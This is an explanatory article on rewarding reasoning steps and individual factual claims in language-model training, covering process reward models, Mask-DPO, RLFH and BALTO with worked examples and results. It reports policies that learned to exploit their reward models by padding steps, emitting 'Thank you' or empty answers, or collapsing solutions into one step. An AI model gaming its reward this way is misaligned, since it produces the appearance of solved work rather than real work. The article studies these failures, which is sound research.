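Rewarding each step separately can discourage a false step even when the final answer is right, if the score measures whether the step is true. Many step scores instead measure how much a step helps reach the answer. Scores meant to measure correctness come from models that rate many wrong steps as correct, and policies trained on these scores alone have repeatedly learned to score well without solving the problem.

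FSPO and FARCA could compare sentences with passages from Wikipedia. A step in a mathematics solution rarely has a matching passage, so developers train a *process reward model*, which scores the latest step based on the problem and the solution so far.

### Labels from people

The best-known collection of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023). Labellers marked each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and all remaining steps were negative. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a worked solution that might have biased them towards one approach.

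Under these rules, a correct remark that doesn't advance the solution is neutral, and a false remark is negative even if it does no harm. But in the second phase of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no labels.

A common design resembles InstructGPT's reward model, but gives each step $i$ a probability $r_i$ of being correct. With a label $\hat y_i$ of 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

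$$-\sum_i \big[\hat y_i \log r_i + (1-\hat y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big].$$

Lightman and colleagues used their model to choose among finished solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over a judge trained on final answers at about 8%. Choosing among solutions is an easier test than training, because the policy that wrote them doesn't adapt to the judge.

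### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. Math-Shepherd, which Zhang describes as the pioneer of this approach, has a model finish the solution several times from each step. It labels the step correct if enough of these attempts reach the right answer. OmegaPRM, a later method, saves computation by using binary search to find the first bad step. It tests the middle of a solution, then searches the later half if the continuations succeed and the earlier half if they fail. A 32-step solution takes about five tests.

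Both methods test whether the right answer can still be reached. The table applies this test to two earlier examples: the question about which element Marie Curie named after her native country, and the price of an 80-euro item after a 15% increase, which is 92 euros. We assume that the model does not correct its earlier steps.

| Step | True or false | Do continuations reach the right answer? | Automatic label |
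|---|---|---|---|
| "She died in 1936" | False | Yes | Correct |
| "15% of 80 is 14" | False | Rarely | Wrong |
| "80 + 14 = 94", after that mistake | True | No | Wrong |
| "80 + 14 = 92", after that mistake | False | Yes | Correct |

The false date passes the test because it doesn't affect the answer. In the price problem, a true sum fails the test and a false one passes. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call such labels value-based and point out that a logically correct step may not make the right answer more likely.

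The share of successful continuations estimates $Q(h,a)$. Like other forms of finer credit, these labels can therefore make updates less noisy, but they add no information about whether a claim is true.

How often a step's usefulness differs from its correctness depends on the task. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Wrong steps in software testing probably tend to spoil the result, while answers about people or history leave more room for false statements that don't affect the result.

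### Labels that test the step itself

Some recent methods check the reasoning more directly. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. By this standard, "80 + 14 = 94" is valid and "80 + 14 = 92" is not. But a false conclusion also counts as valid if it follows correctly from a false premise.

*LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a version in Lean, a formal language whose software can check proofs, and labels the step according to the result of that check. This is close to a test of truth for mathematics, but it can reject sound steps. In one solution, a step correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but it failed because its Lean version named the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept.

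Without a formal checker, even capable judges may disagree. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for information before they answer. One language model labelled the steps, and a stronger one audited the labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance level, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The last figure is rough, because reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit. The judges also had to decide whether a reasoning step provided "new useful information", so the labels again depended partly on usefulness.

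### From step scores to token updates

A training algorithm still has to turn step scores into an advantage for each token. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, describe the usual method. The score for a step lands on the step's last token, and every other token gets zero. The advantage of a token is then the sum of all scores from that point to the end of the response, minus a baseline:

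$$A_t = \sum_{i \ge k(t)} r_i - b,$$

where $k(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and a perfect judge gives the nine true steps a score of 1 and the false one a score of 0, for a total of 9. Correcting the false step would raise the policy's total to 10, but leaving it in and adding two trivial true steps would raise the total to 11.

| Response | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
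|---|---|---|
| Nine true steps and one false step | 9 | 0 |
| The same, plus ten trivial true steps | 19 | 0 |
| Ten true steps | 10 | 1 |

If the fourth step is false, its tokens get a sum of 6 from the six true steps after it, whereas a true fourth step would have got 7. The sum therefore discourages the false step, even though the true final step gets only 1. If the model writes the false version 30% of the time, that version's logit changes by an average of 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 per sample, before scaling by the learning rate. The weakness of using the sum is that the policy also controls the number of steps.

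Cheng and colleagues propose scoring a solution by its worst step. Tokens up to and including that step get its score, and later tokens get zero. Padding then adds no reward, and only correcting the false step raises the result from 0 to 1. But the rule is all-or-nothing, like the binary factual score for whole responses, so correcting one step doesn't raise the score if another is false. If each of the other nine steps is true 95% of the time, all nine are true 63% of the time, and the average push against the false version shrinks from 0.21 to 0.13.

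In practice they use a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the solution with one false step gets a total of about 0.0004 instead of exactly 0. The rest of the training code stays the same.

An example from their training shows the difference with scores from a real reward model, which could be negative. The first three steps of the nine-step solution only planned the work. Under the sum, they got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 before any baseline. The fourth step, which began the actual solution, scored well on its own (0.90) but got −0.17 because of the errors that followed. Such updates teach a model to plan rather than solve. Under the softened minimum, every step got a negative value, and the first wrong step got the lowest, −0.32.

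Adding up success rates from sampled continuations causes a similar problem, because a solution can collect reward by lingering at points from which success is likely. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this can favour the wrong policy. They construct a case in which the best policy under such rewards falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward. Rewarding the change in the success rate avoids this. If $V(s_t)$ is the chance of success before step $t$ under some fixed policy, and $R$ is the final outcome, the changes add up to

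$$\sum_t \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = R - V(s_1).$$

All reasoning paths that reach the same outcome receive the same total reward, so padding a response with extra steps doesn't increase its reward. But as with VinePPO, a false step isn't penalized if it leaves the chance of success unchanged.

### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. The combined reward included step scores for every problem and a check of the final answer for a tenth of them.

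| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, and some final answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score had dropped to about 30, well below the untrained model's. Training with the minimum reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training on final answers, in about 30% as many updates.

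The combined reward's score of 53.3 may overstate its advantage. Of its five-point lead over rewarding final answers alone, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which it solved nine more problems. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run. Still, the combined reward came first for all three models.

The minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. In the run that used only step scores, the reward rose sharply around update 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step from left to right, without information about whether more text follows, so it gave these openings high scores. With a different baseline, the policy put its whole solution into one step.

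Other groups have seen the same pattern. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained on step labels again led to empty or nonsensical responses. One trained without such labels worked for longer, but the policy eventually began to write a single step and stop. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward rose throughout training, while the agents' success rate peaked and then declined.

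In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by tying step scores to the final answer. Their reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that the earlier steps did not. The step's reward is $\log(1-h_t)$, which is never above zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total. In their experiments, the method resisted exploitation better than earlier process reward models and did about as well as checking final answers. But tying scores to the final answer also weakens the incentive to be truthful, because a wrong date that leaves the right answer within reach should bring no penalty.

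All these experiments measure success by final answers. Apart from Uesato and colleagues, few researchers have checked whether rewarding each step reduces the number of false steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

### Wrong steps that look right

Rewarding true steps also requires a judge that can recognise false ones. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on PRMBench, a set of solutions with labelled steps. Their main baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps. They retrained that baseline with their own method, PRISM.

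| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 17 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26 points |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26 points |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34 points |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 47.1% | 40 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41 points |

If an accepted step earns 1 and a rejected step 0, the average push against a false step is proportional to the value in the last column. The push of 0.21 in the earlier example, which assumed a perfect judge, falls to about 0.055 with the Qwen model and 0.084 with PRISM. These averages assume that the judge errs at random. A real judge may accept the same plausible error every time. Training then does not discourage that error, and it reinforces the error if the judge also rejects the true alternative.

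Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency partly to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong even if it follows many correct ones. The standard loss treats each step separately, so a model can do fairly well by approving whatever reads smoothly. Unbalanced labels can't fully explain every judge's errors, since GenPRM is too strict and rejects almost half of the correct steps.

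PRISM trains on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one better and one worse, using a loss with the same form as the one for InstructGPT's reward model. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs, and the researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of an earlier point. Training moved gradually from easy pairs to hard ones. The share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69.3% with the old model to 47.1% with PRISM, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. PRISM offered a better trade-off between these errors across the thresholds tested, so a stricter threshold on the old model would not have achieved the same result.

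Two of these choices limit what PRISM can learn about truth. A later step from the same solution may be true but premature, so many of the added pairs train PRISM to recognize the order of an argument. The researchers also discarded pairs in which the reward model scored the worse step higher, because such pairs are hard to learn from, but they probably include the most convincing errors.

They argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones, and prove it for choosing the best of many responses. Suppose 20% of responses are right, and a judge accepts all of these and half of the wrong ones. However many responses the model writes, a choice among the accepted ones is right only a third of the time (0.2/(0.2 + 0.4)). If the judge instead rejects some right responses, the model just has to write more. The proof does not carry over directly to training, where how strongly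 the reward favors a true step over a false one depends on the difference between their acceptance rates, so both kinds of error weaken this preference equally.

Training with PRISM gave mixed results. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM as the reward, compared with 31.2% with the original judge. With PRISM, it also did better on AMC and MATH-500 but slightly worse on Minerva and OlympiadBench. It solved no AIME problems with either reward. The comparison did not include a run with an outcome reward.

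### Why DeepSeek left step rewards out

DeepSeek decided against step rewards when it trained R1 to reason. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have required more computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to check the answer and the format. Training with these rules raised the accuracy of R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 competition.

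*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of the project, adds that DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them. DeepSeek had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct.

These reasons fit the later experiments and the assessment by Liu and colleagues that process reward models often help to select or search for solutions, while their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. But DeepSeek wanted a model that solves problems. Its success shows that step rewards are unnecessary for that purpose, but we still don't know how many false steps remain in the correct solutions. DeepSeek also made this choice while developing R1, so the leading open models of 2026 may use a different method.

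DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests, where rules could not check the answer. It limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage because it found that training with them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

### What the theory says about outcome rewards

There is also a theoretical case against collecting step labels. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from a single total score does not require vastly more data than learning from a score for every step.

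They consider a set of $n$ recorded attempts, each with $H$ steps and only a total reward $R$. Their method looks for a reward function $r$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2,$$

where $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$ and $a_h$ is the step taken. An algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones. For any policy, the error in its estimated total reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

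$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the recorded data contain it.

The main achievement is that $C$ compares policies at single steps rather than over whole sequences. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 30 choices, it is about a billion times as likely to produce the whole sequence. The single-step ratio can be much smaller when many sequences pass through the same situations. Outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in $H$. Those factors can still be large. If $H$ grows from 10 to 100, keeping the bound constant takes 1,000 times as many attempts.

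The theorem assumes data collected in advance, whereas PPO and GRPO keep generating new responses. It also assumes that the data cover what the new policy does, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. The coverage condition is especially demanding for language models because the situation before each token consists of all the text so far, and only one sequence leads to it. Covering single steps then amounts to covering whole sequences, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss DPO. Process supervision faces the same difficulty, so the comparison may still hold, but the guarantee could be too weak to be useful in practice.

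The theorem also concerns only how much reward a policy earns. If the reward depends only on the final answer, and a date in the reasoning doesn't affect that answer, the correct step reward for stating the date is zero whether the year is right or wrong. The method can learn this perfectly without learning which year is true. An accurate total also doesn't guarantee accurate step scores. If two steps always occur together and earn a total reward of 1, giving all the credit to the first fits the data as well as giving it all to the second.

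The result would be more relevant to truthfulness if the total included a deduction for every false step. Under the theorem's assumptions, a learner could then use the totals alone to find a policy that avoids those deductions, without anyone marking which steps were false.

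## What happens when each factual claim in an answer gets its own reward?

If each claim has its own reward, training can make a false claim less likely even when the rest of the answer scores well. Several groups have compared this approach with giving the whole answer one score. Claim-level rewards improved accuracy more, but the single score achieved between a sixth and nearly all of the same gain. Claim-level rewards also need accurate labels, and a model trained with them can learn to copy its sources or pad its answers.

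### From a verdict to an update

Most methods work much like FARCA. A language model splits the answer into claims, a verifier checks each one against evidence, and software matches the verdicts to tokens. The methods differ in how much text they penalise.

The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, died in 1936" gets only the year wrong. A method that labels sentences penalises "Warsaw" along with "1936". One that labels claims penalises "died in 1936", and some methods penalise only the year. Matching a claim to its tokens takes care because an extracted claim is often worded differently from the answer. For example, a model might extract the true claim as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", which doesn't appear word for word in the sentence.

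The algorithm also affects which tokens a claim's reward influences. PPO usually assigns the reward to the claim's last token, as with step scores, and the reward also counts towards the advantages of earlier tokens. A wrong year therefore partly penalizes the decision to mention Curie's death. Methods based on GRPO can set each token's advantage directly, so the reward for the year can apply to that token alone.

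### Separate rewards for separate faults

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave an early demonstration with PPO. Their model, T5-large, answered questions using a set of passages. Paid workers marked three kinds of fault: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; facts that the passages contradicted or didn't support; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. The relevance model scored parts of sentences, the factuality model scored whole sentences, and the completeness model scored the entire answer. Before weighting, the factuality model gave a sentence +1 if it looked correct and −1 if it didn't.

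Wu and colleagues also had workers from the same group compare pairs of answers, and used these comparisons for ordinary preference training. According to the factuality model, 74.9% of sentences had no factual error before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after training with the three separate rewards. Preference training achieved almost half the improvement of the separate rewards, although the comparisons did not mark which sentences were false. The workers chose based on all the errors they could find, so factual errors still affected the single score. People who checked a sample of answers also found far fewer factual errors after preference training, but more irrelevance and repetition. The automatic figures may favour the separate rewards, because the factuality model that produced them was also one of those rewards.

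On a separate set of questions, training with all three rewards raised the share of sentences without a factual error from 73.5% to 82.5%, while training without the factuality reward lowered it to 64.0%. Without that reward, the model learned to answer directly instead of drawing on the passages, which improved its relevance score but led it to invent more facts. This looks like hitchhiking, since the false claims accompanied the directness that earned the reward. When the relevance reward was removed instead, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became almost 80% longer.

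### True claims in rejected answers

Ordinary DPO also penalizes true statements in the dispreferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by leaving some sentences out of the update.

For each question, the model in training writes several answers, and an annotation model called ANAH-v2 labels each sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the dispreferred one. Ordinary DPO adds up the change in log-probability over all the sentences $s_i$ of each answer. Mask-DPO uses only the true sentences of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the false sentences of the dispreferred answer $y_l$:

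$$M_w = \sum_{\substack{s_i \in y_w \\ s_i\ \text{true}}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{\substack{s_j \in y_l \\ s_j\ \text{false}}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}.$$

Training then minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from it. Suppose a biography with the false year 1936 is preferred to one with the correct year, 1934. The mask stops training from reinforcing the false sentence in the preferred answer and from penalising the true sentence in the other. It doesn't penalise 1936 in the preferred answer, so the false year gets a direct penalty only when it appears in a dispreferred one.

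As a simplified case, suppose two answers cover the same ten points, each answer independently gets each point right half the time, and the answer with more true statements is preferred. Among pairs that disagree on one particular point, the preferred answer has the true version about 71% of the time. Ordinary DPO therefore favours the truth on average, but about 29% of these updates favour the false version. Masking removes those updates and keeps the rest.

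Masking also lets the model learn from pairs in which both answers make the same true or false statement, where ordinary DPO's two pushes would roughly cancel. It counts only the preferred copy of a true statement and only the dispreferred copy of a false one. This changes the average update because the verdicts on individual statements now affect training directly, whereas assigning credit more accurately for an unchanged reward would leave the average update the same.

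The table shows the results for Llama3.1-8B on 177 questions about topics that did not appear in training. FactScore is a separate tool that splits an answer into small claims and measures the share that evidence supports.

| Training | True sentences | False sentences | Share true | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
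| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

Ordinary DPO achieved about two thirds of the improvement on both measures, mostly by removing false sentences. With masks, the model wrote about 100 more true sentences and 45 fewer false ones than with ordinary DPO. The extra true sentences suggest that no longer penalising true sentences in dispreferred answers helped. But Gu and colleagues always applied both masks together, so the gain could also have come from no longer reinforcing false sentences in preferred answers. The gain was much smaller on FactScore, which is the more independent check because ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data.

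On biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. False facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, an earlier method that uses DPO without masks, reached 38.0% and kept 15.9 true facts. FactTune chose its pairs with a different tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, but it provides no evidence that masking preserves true content on this task.

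Because the test questions covered new topics, much of the improvement must have carried over through shared parameters. Gu and colleagues tested this by training on the topics closest to the test topics or those furthest from them, as measured by the model's internal representations. Training on the closest topics led to a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the furthest topics and 70.6% and 71.1% for two random groups. Training against false claims in one area can therefore reduce them in related areas. Presumably, the effect of reinforcing false claims could spread in the same way.

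Gu and colleagues also tried giving the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the dispreferred ones. After training on these answers, the share of true sentences fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's 49.2%, and the total number of sentences more than doubled. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two prompts. The preferred answers probably also contained facts that the model couldn't recall without the document, so training may have encouraged it to make claims beyond what it had learned.

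### A model that checks its own statements

Gu and colleagues used a separate model to label sentences. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had the model in training check its own work, a method called Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH).

The model splits its answer into sentences and then into single statements. It compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages and gives it one of five labels, ranging from correct to wrong, with one for statements that can't be judged from the passages. It also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5. The truth reward depends on both ratings, so an error in an informative statement can be penalized more than an error in a trivial one. To discourage empty answers, each sentence also earns a reward that rises, at a decreasing rate,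 with the informativeness of its statements. Software matches each statement to the answer by finding the longest sequence they share, and places the truth reward on the last matching token. PPO then trains the model on these rewards.

A model that judges its own answers might approve its own mistakes, and Wen and colleagues warn that this could reinforce errors that people would find hard to detect. In their experiments, accuracy still improved, as measured by a larger model using FactScore. Llama-3.1-8B's average over three tests rose from 63.9% to 68.6% when it judged itself, and to between 66.3% and 67.9% when one of three fixed models judged it. Self-judging may have worked because checking a statement against a passage is easier than recalling the fact. The choice of judge affected how much the model wrote more than it affected accuracy. The number of true statements per biography fell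 from 17.7 to 5.7 with the weakest judge, but only to 17.3 with self-judging.

### Penalising only the wrong words

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) narrowed the penalty to individual words. Their questions came with reference documents, and they counted an answer as faithful if the documents supported all its claims. An answer can meet this standard and still be false. ConFiQA, one of their three datasets, contains deliberately altered facts, and a model does well on it by following the documents even where they are wrong.

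They first examined Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions from the FinLLM-Eval dataset. On average, only 2.77% of an answer's tokens were wrong. But when the model answered each question eight times, 94.7% of the sets of eight contained at least one answer with an error. A whole-response penalty for errors therefore applies often, and almost all the tokens it affects are correct.

BALTO uses a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as its evaluator. The evaluator lists the claims, compares them with the documents and copies out the shortest piece of text that makes a claim wrong. In the false claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that might be just "11.4%". If $N^-$ is the number of wrong tokens in the answer and $N^+$ the number of tokens in supported claims, each token gets the advantage

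$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong,} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The last case includes the correct words in a false claim. In an answer with both kinds of token, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero. If the answer has no errors, every token gets zero advantage, so the model gains nothing by adding safe claims.

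Suppose that nine true statements in the Curie biography take up 45 tokens and the only error is the year 1936, a single token. The year gets −1, each of the 45 tokens gets 1/45, or about 0.022, and "she died in" gets nothing. In the earlier calculation, the model gave 1934 a probability of 60%, 1936 a probability of 25% and a third year 15%. With a whole-response advantage of +0.3, writing 1936 raised its logit by 0.225. Under BALTO, writing 1936 lowers its logit by 0.75, before scaling by the learning rate. Averaged over all three years, the logit for 1936 falls by 0.15 per sample and the logit for 1934 rises by 0.24. The correct year's logit rises even though writing it gets no reward here, because each penalty for a wrong year raises the logits of the other years.

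Li and colleagues prove that this approach makes updates less noisy if four times the mean squared number of wrong tokens is less than the answer's length. The proof assumes a particular correlation pattern between token gradients and compares the noise only between answers with the same reward and labels. An answer with 2.77% wrong tokens meets the condition only if it is shorter than about 325 tokens. During training on another dataset, RAGTruth, the gradients were much smaller with BALTO, averaging 0.020, than with the whole-response methods, which averaged 0.145 to 0.214.

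They also argue that GRPO's penalty for an incorrect answer grows without limit as errors become rare. With a binary reward and groups of eight, however, the penalty can't exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6.

The table compares training methods for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval. An answer counts as informative if it contains at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer to the same question. The combined score is the product of the two shares.

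| Training | Answers without errors | Informative answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | (reference) | 34.6 |
| Binary reward for the whole answer | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3 |
| Share of supported claims | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 59.4% | 82.0% | 48.7 |
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |

On this test, the share-of-claims reward, which scores the whole response, achieved nearly all of BALTO's gain in accuracy. BALTO scored only 0.8 points higher in accuracy, but 6.8 points higher in informativeness. Its advantage in accuracy was larger elsewhere. On RAGTruth, 1.6% of answers contained an error with BALTO, compared with 8.0% with the share-of-claims reward, though BALTO's answers were slightly less informative. In each of the eight combinations of model and dataset that Li and colleagues tested, the better of the two whole-response rewards achieved between 79% and 99%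 of BALTO's improvement in accuracy.

### How much finer credit adds

In *FoRAG*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions from web pages, rewarding either the whole answer or each sentence. They got the best results when they checked each claim in a sentence separately and combined the verdicts into one score for the sentence. This gave the reward model more information, but the smallest unit rewarded was still a sentence.

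In the table, the last column shows how much of the total improvement a single score per answer achieved.

| Study and model | What it measured | Before | One score | Finer rewards | Share from one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, T5-large | Sentences without errors | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% | 48% |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama2-7B | Chinese answers consistent with sources | 65.8% | 75.6% | 82.2% | 60% |
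| Gu and colleagues, Llama3.1-8B | True sentences | 49.2% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 68% |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | FactScore | 63.8% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 43% |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | FactScore | 63.9% | 64.7% | 68.6% | 17% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Financial answers without errors | 34.6% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 99% |

The RLFH experiments come closest to isolating the effect of credit assignment, because the single score combined the same feedback as the finer rewards. Finer credit accounted for more than half of the improvement in both models, but the total improvement was only three to five points. With the single score, PPO also depended on its value model to estimate which statements had affected the score, and value models can do this badly. GRPO needs no value model, which may be one reason whole-response rewards did so much better in the BALTO experiments.

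The accuracy measure also favored whole-response rewards in those experiments. Li and colleagues counted the answers with no errors, which is what their binary reward rewarded. Once nine in ten answers pass, another method has little room to improve the figure.

### What happens to the rest of the answer

Whole-response rewards and BALTO discourage errors at different points in the text. Suppose a model gives a company's growth rate correctly 60% of the time. Under a binary whole-response reward, mentioning the growth rate lowers the expected reward. The model can raise it by getting the number right more often or by leaving it out. BALTO penalises the wrong number but gives the words leading up to it an advantage of zero, so it doesn't directly discourage mentioning the growth rate.

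Marking only the number as wrong makes sense when the correct number is in the documents. A model that answers from memory may not know the correct number, and it would then be better to leave the claim out. BALTO cannot directly teach this if its evaluator marks only the number as wrong. Li and colleagues designed the method for answers based on documents and did little testing without them.

Finer rewards don't always preserve more content than a single score. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Llama made 6.2 true statements per answer after training with RLFH and 3.6 after training with a single score. But Qwen made 7.3 with RLFH and 8.1 with the single score. Qwen also responded to fewer requests for biographies after RLFH, 59% compared with 73% before training. RLFH can teach a model to avoid a topic because PPO's advantages take later rewards into account.

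The binary reward seems to have reduced content much more in the BALTO experiments than in the earlier *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where the number of true claims hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies measured content. In *Train for Truth*, biographies lost more than half of their claims, mostly false or unsupported ones. In the BALTO experiments, Li and colleagues compared the total number of claims, including false ones, so they would have counted most of those shorter biographies as uninformative.

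The two studies also trained their models differently. Li and colleagues treated a claim as wrong if the documents didn't support it, while *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* penalised only contradictions. A true claim that the documents don't mention therefore lost the whole reward in Li and colleagues' study but wasn't penalised in the other. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also relied on a drift penalty to keep answers informative, and stopped training if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%. Neither the training objective for BALTO nor the version of GRPO that Li and colleagues describe includes a drift penalty. Neither paper tests how much each of these differences affects the results.

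### When the labels or their weights are wrong

Li and colleagues changed one part of BALTO at a time and trained Qwen3-8B again on the financial questions.

| Version | Answers without errors | Informative answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| No reward for supported tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3 for supported tokens | 40.6% | 62.4% | 25.3 |
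| Fixed reward of 1 for supported tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
| Penalty on all of a false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens labelled wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Fixed rewards for supported tokens undid much of the gain in accuracy. In the Curie biography, a reward of 0.3 for each of 45 supported tokens adds up to 13.5, compared with a penalty of 1 for the wrong year. Such a reward encourages the model to write more claims, and each one is another chance to make an error. FSPO also gives supported claims a positive advantage without balancing it against the penalties, and in these experiments it also produced many claims and frequent errors. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why accuracy was lower with a reward of 0.3 than with a reward of 1.

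Mislabelling supported tokens did much more damage than missing wrong ones. Suppose an answer has 100 supported tokens and five wrong ones. If the evaluator misses one of the five, the other four still get −1, and the advantage of each supported token falls only from 0.05 to 0.04. But if it labels 20 of the supported tokens as wrong, 25 tokens get −1 when only five are wrong, and the advantage of each of the remaining 80 supported tokens rises to 25/80, or about 0.31.

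The average advantage over all 100 supported tokens is still 0.05, because the balancing offsets the extra penalties, but the advantages are now noisy. Their standard deviation rises from zero to about 0.52, ten times the average. Answers without errors, which used to get no update, now get random rewards and penalties as well.

The actual evaluator makes far fewer mistakes of this kind. People checked its verdicts on 90 answers and found that 81.3% of the claims it rejected were unsupported and that it caught 92.4% of all unsupported claims. If tokens followed the same rates, it would wrongly penalise about one of the 100 supported tokens in this example. Li and colleagues did not add label errors to the whole-response rewards, so their results don't show whether finer credit is more sensitive to these errors.

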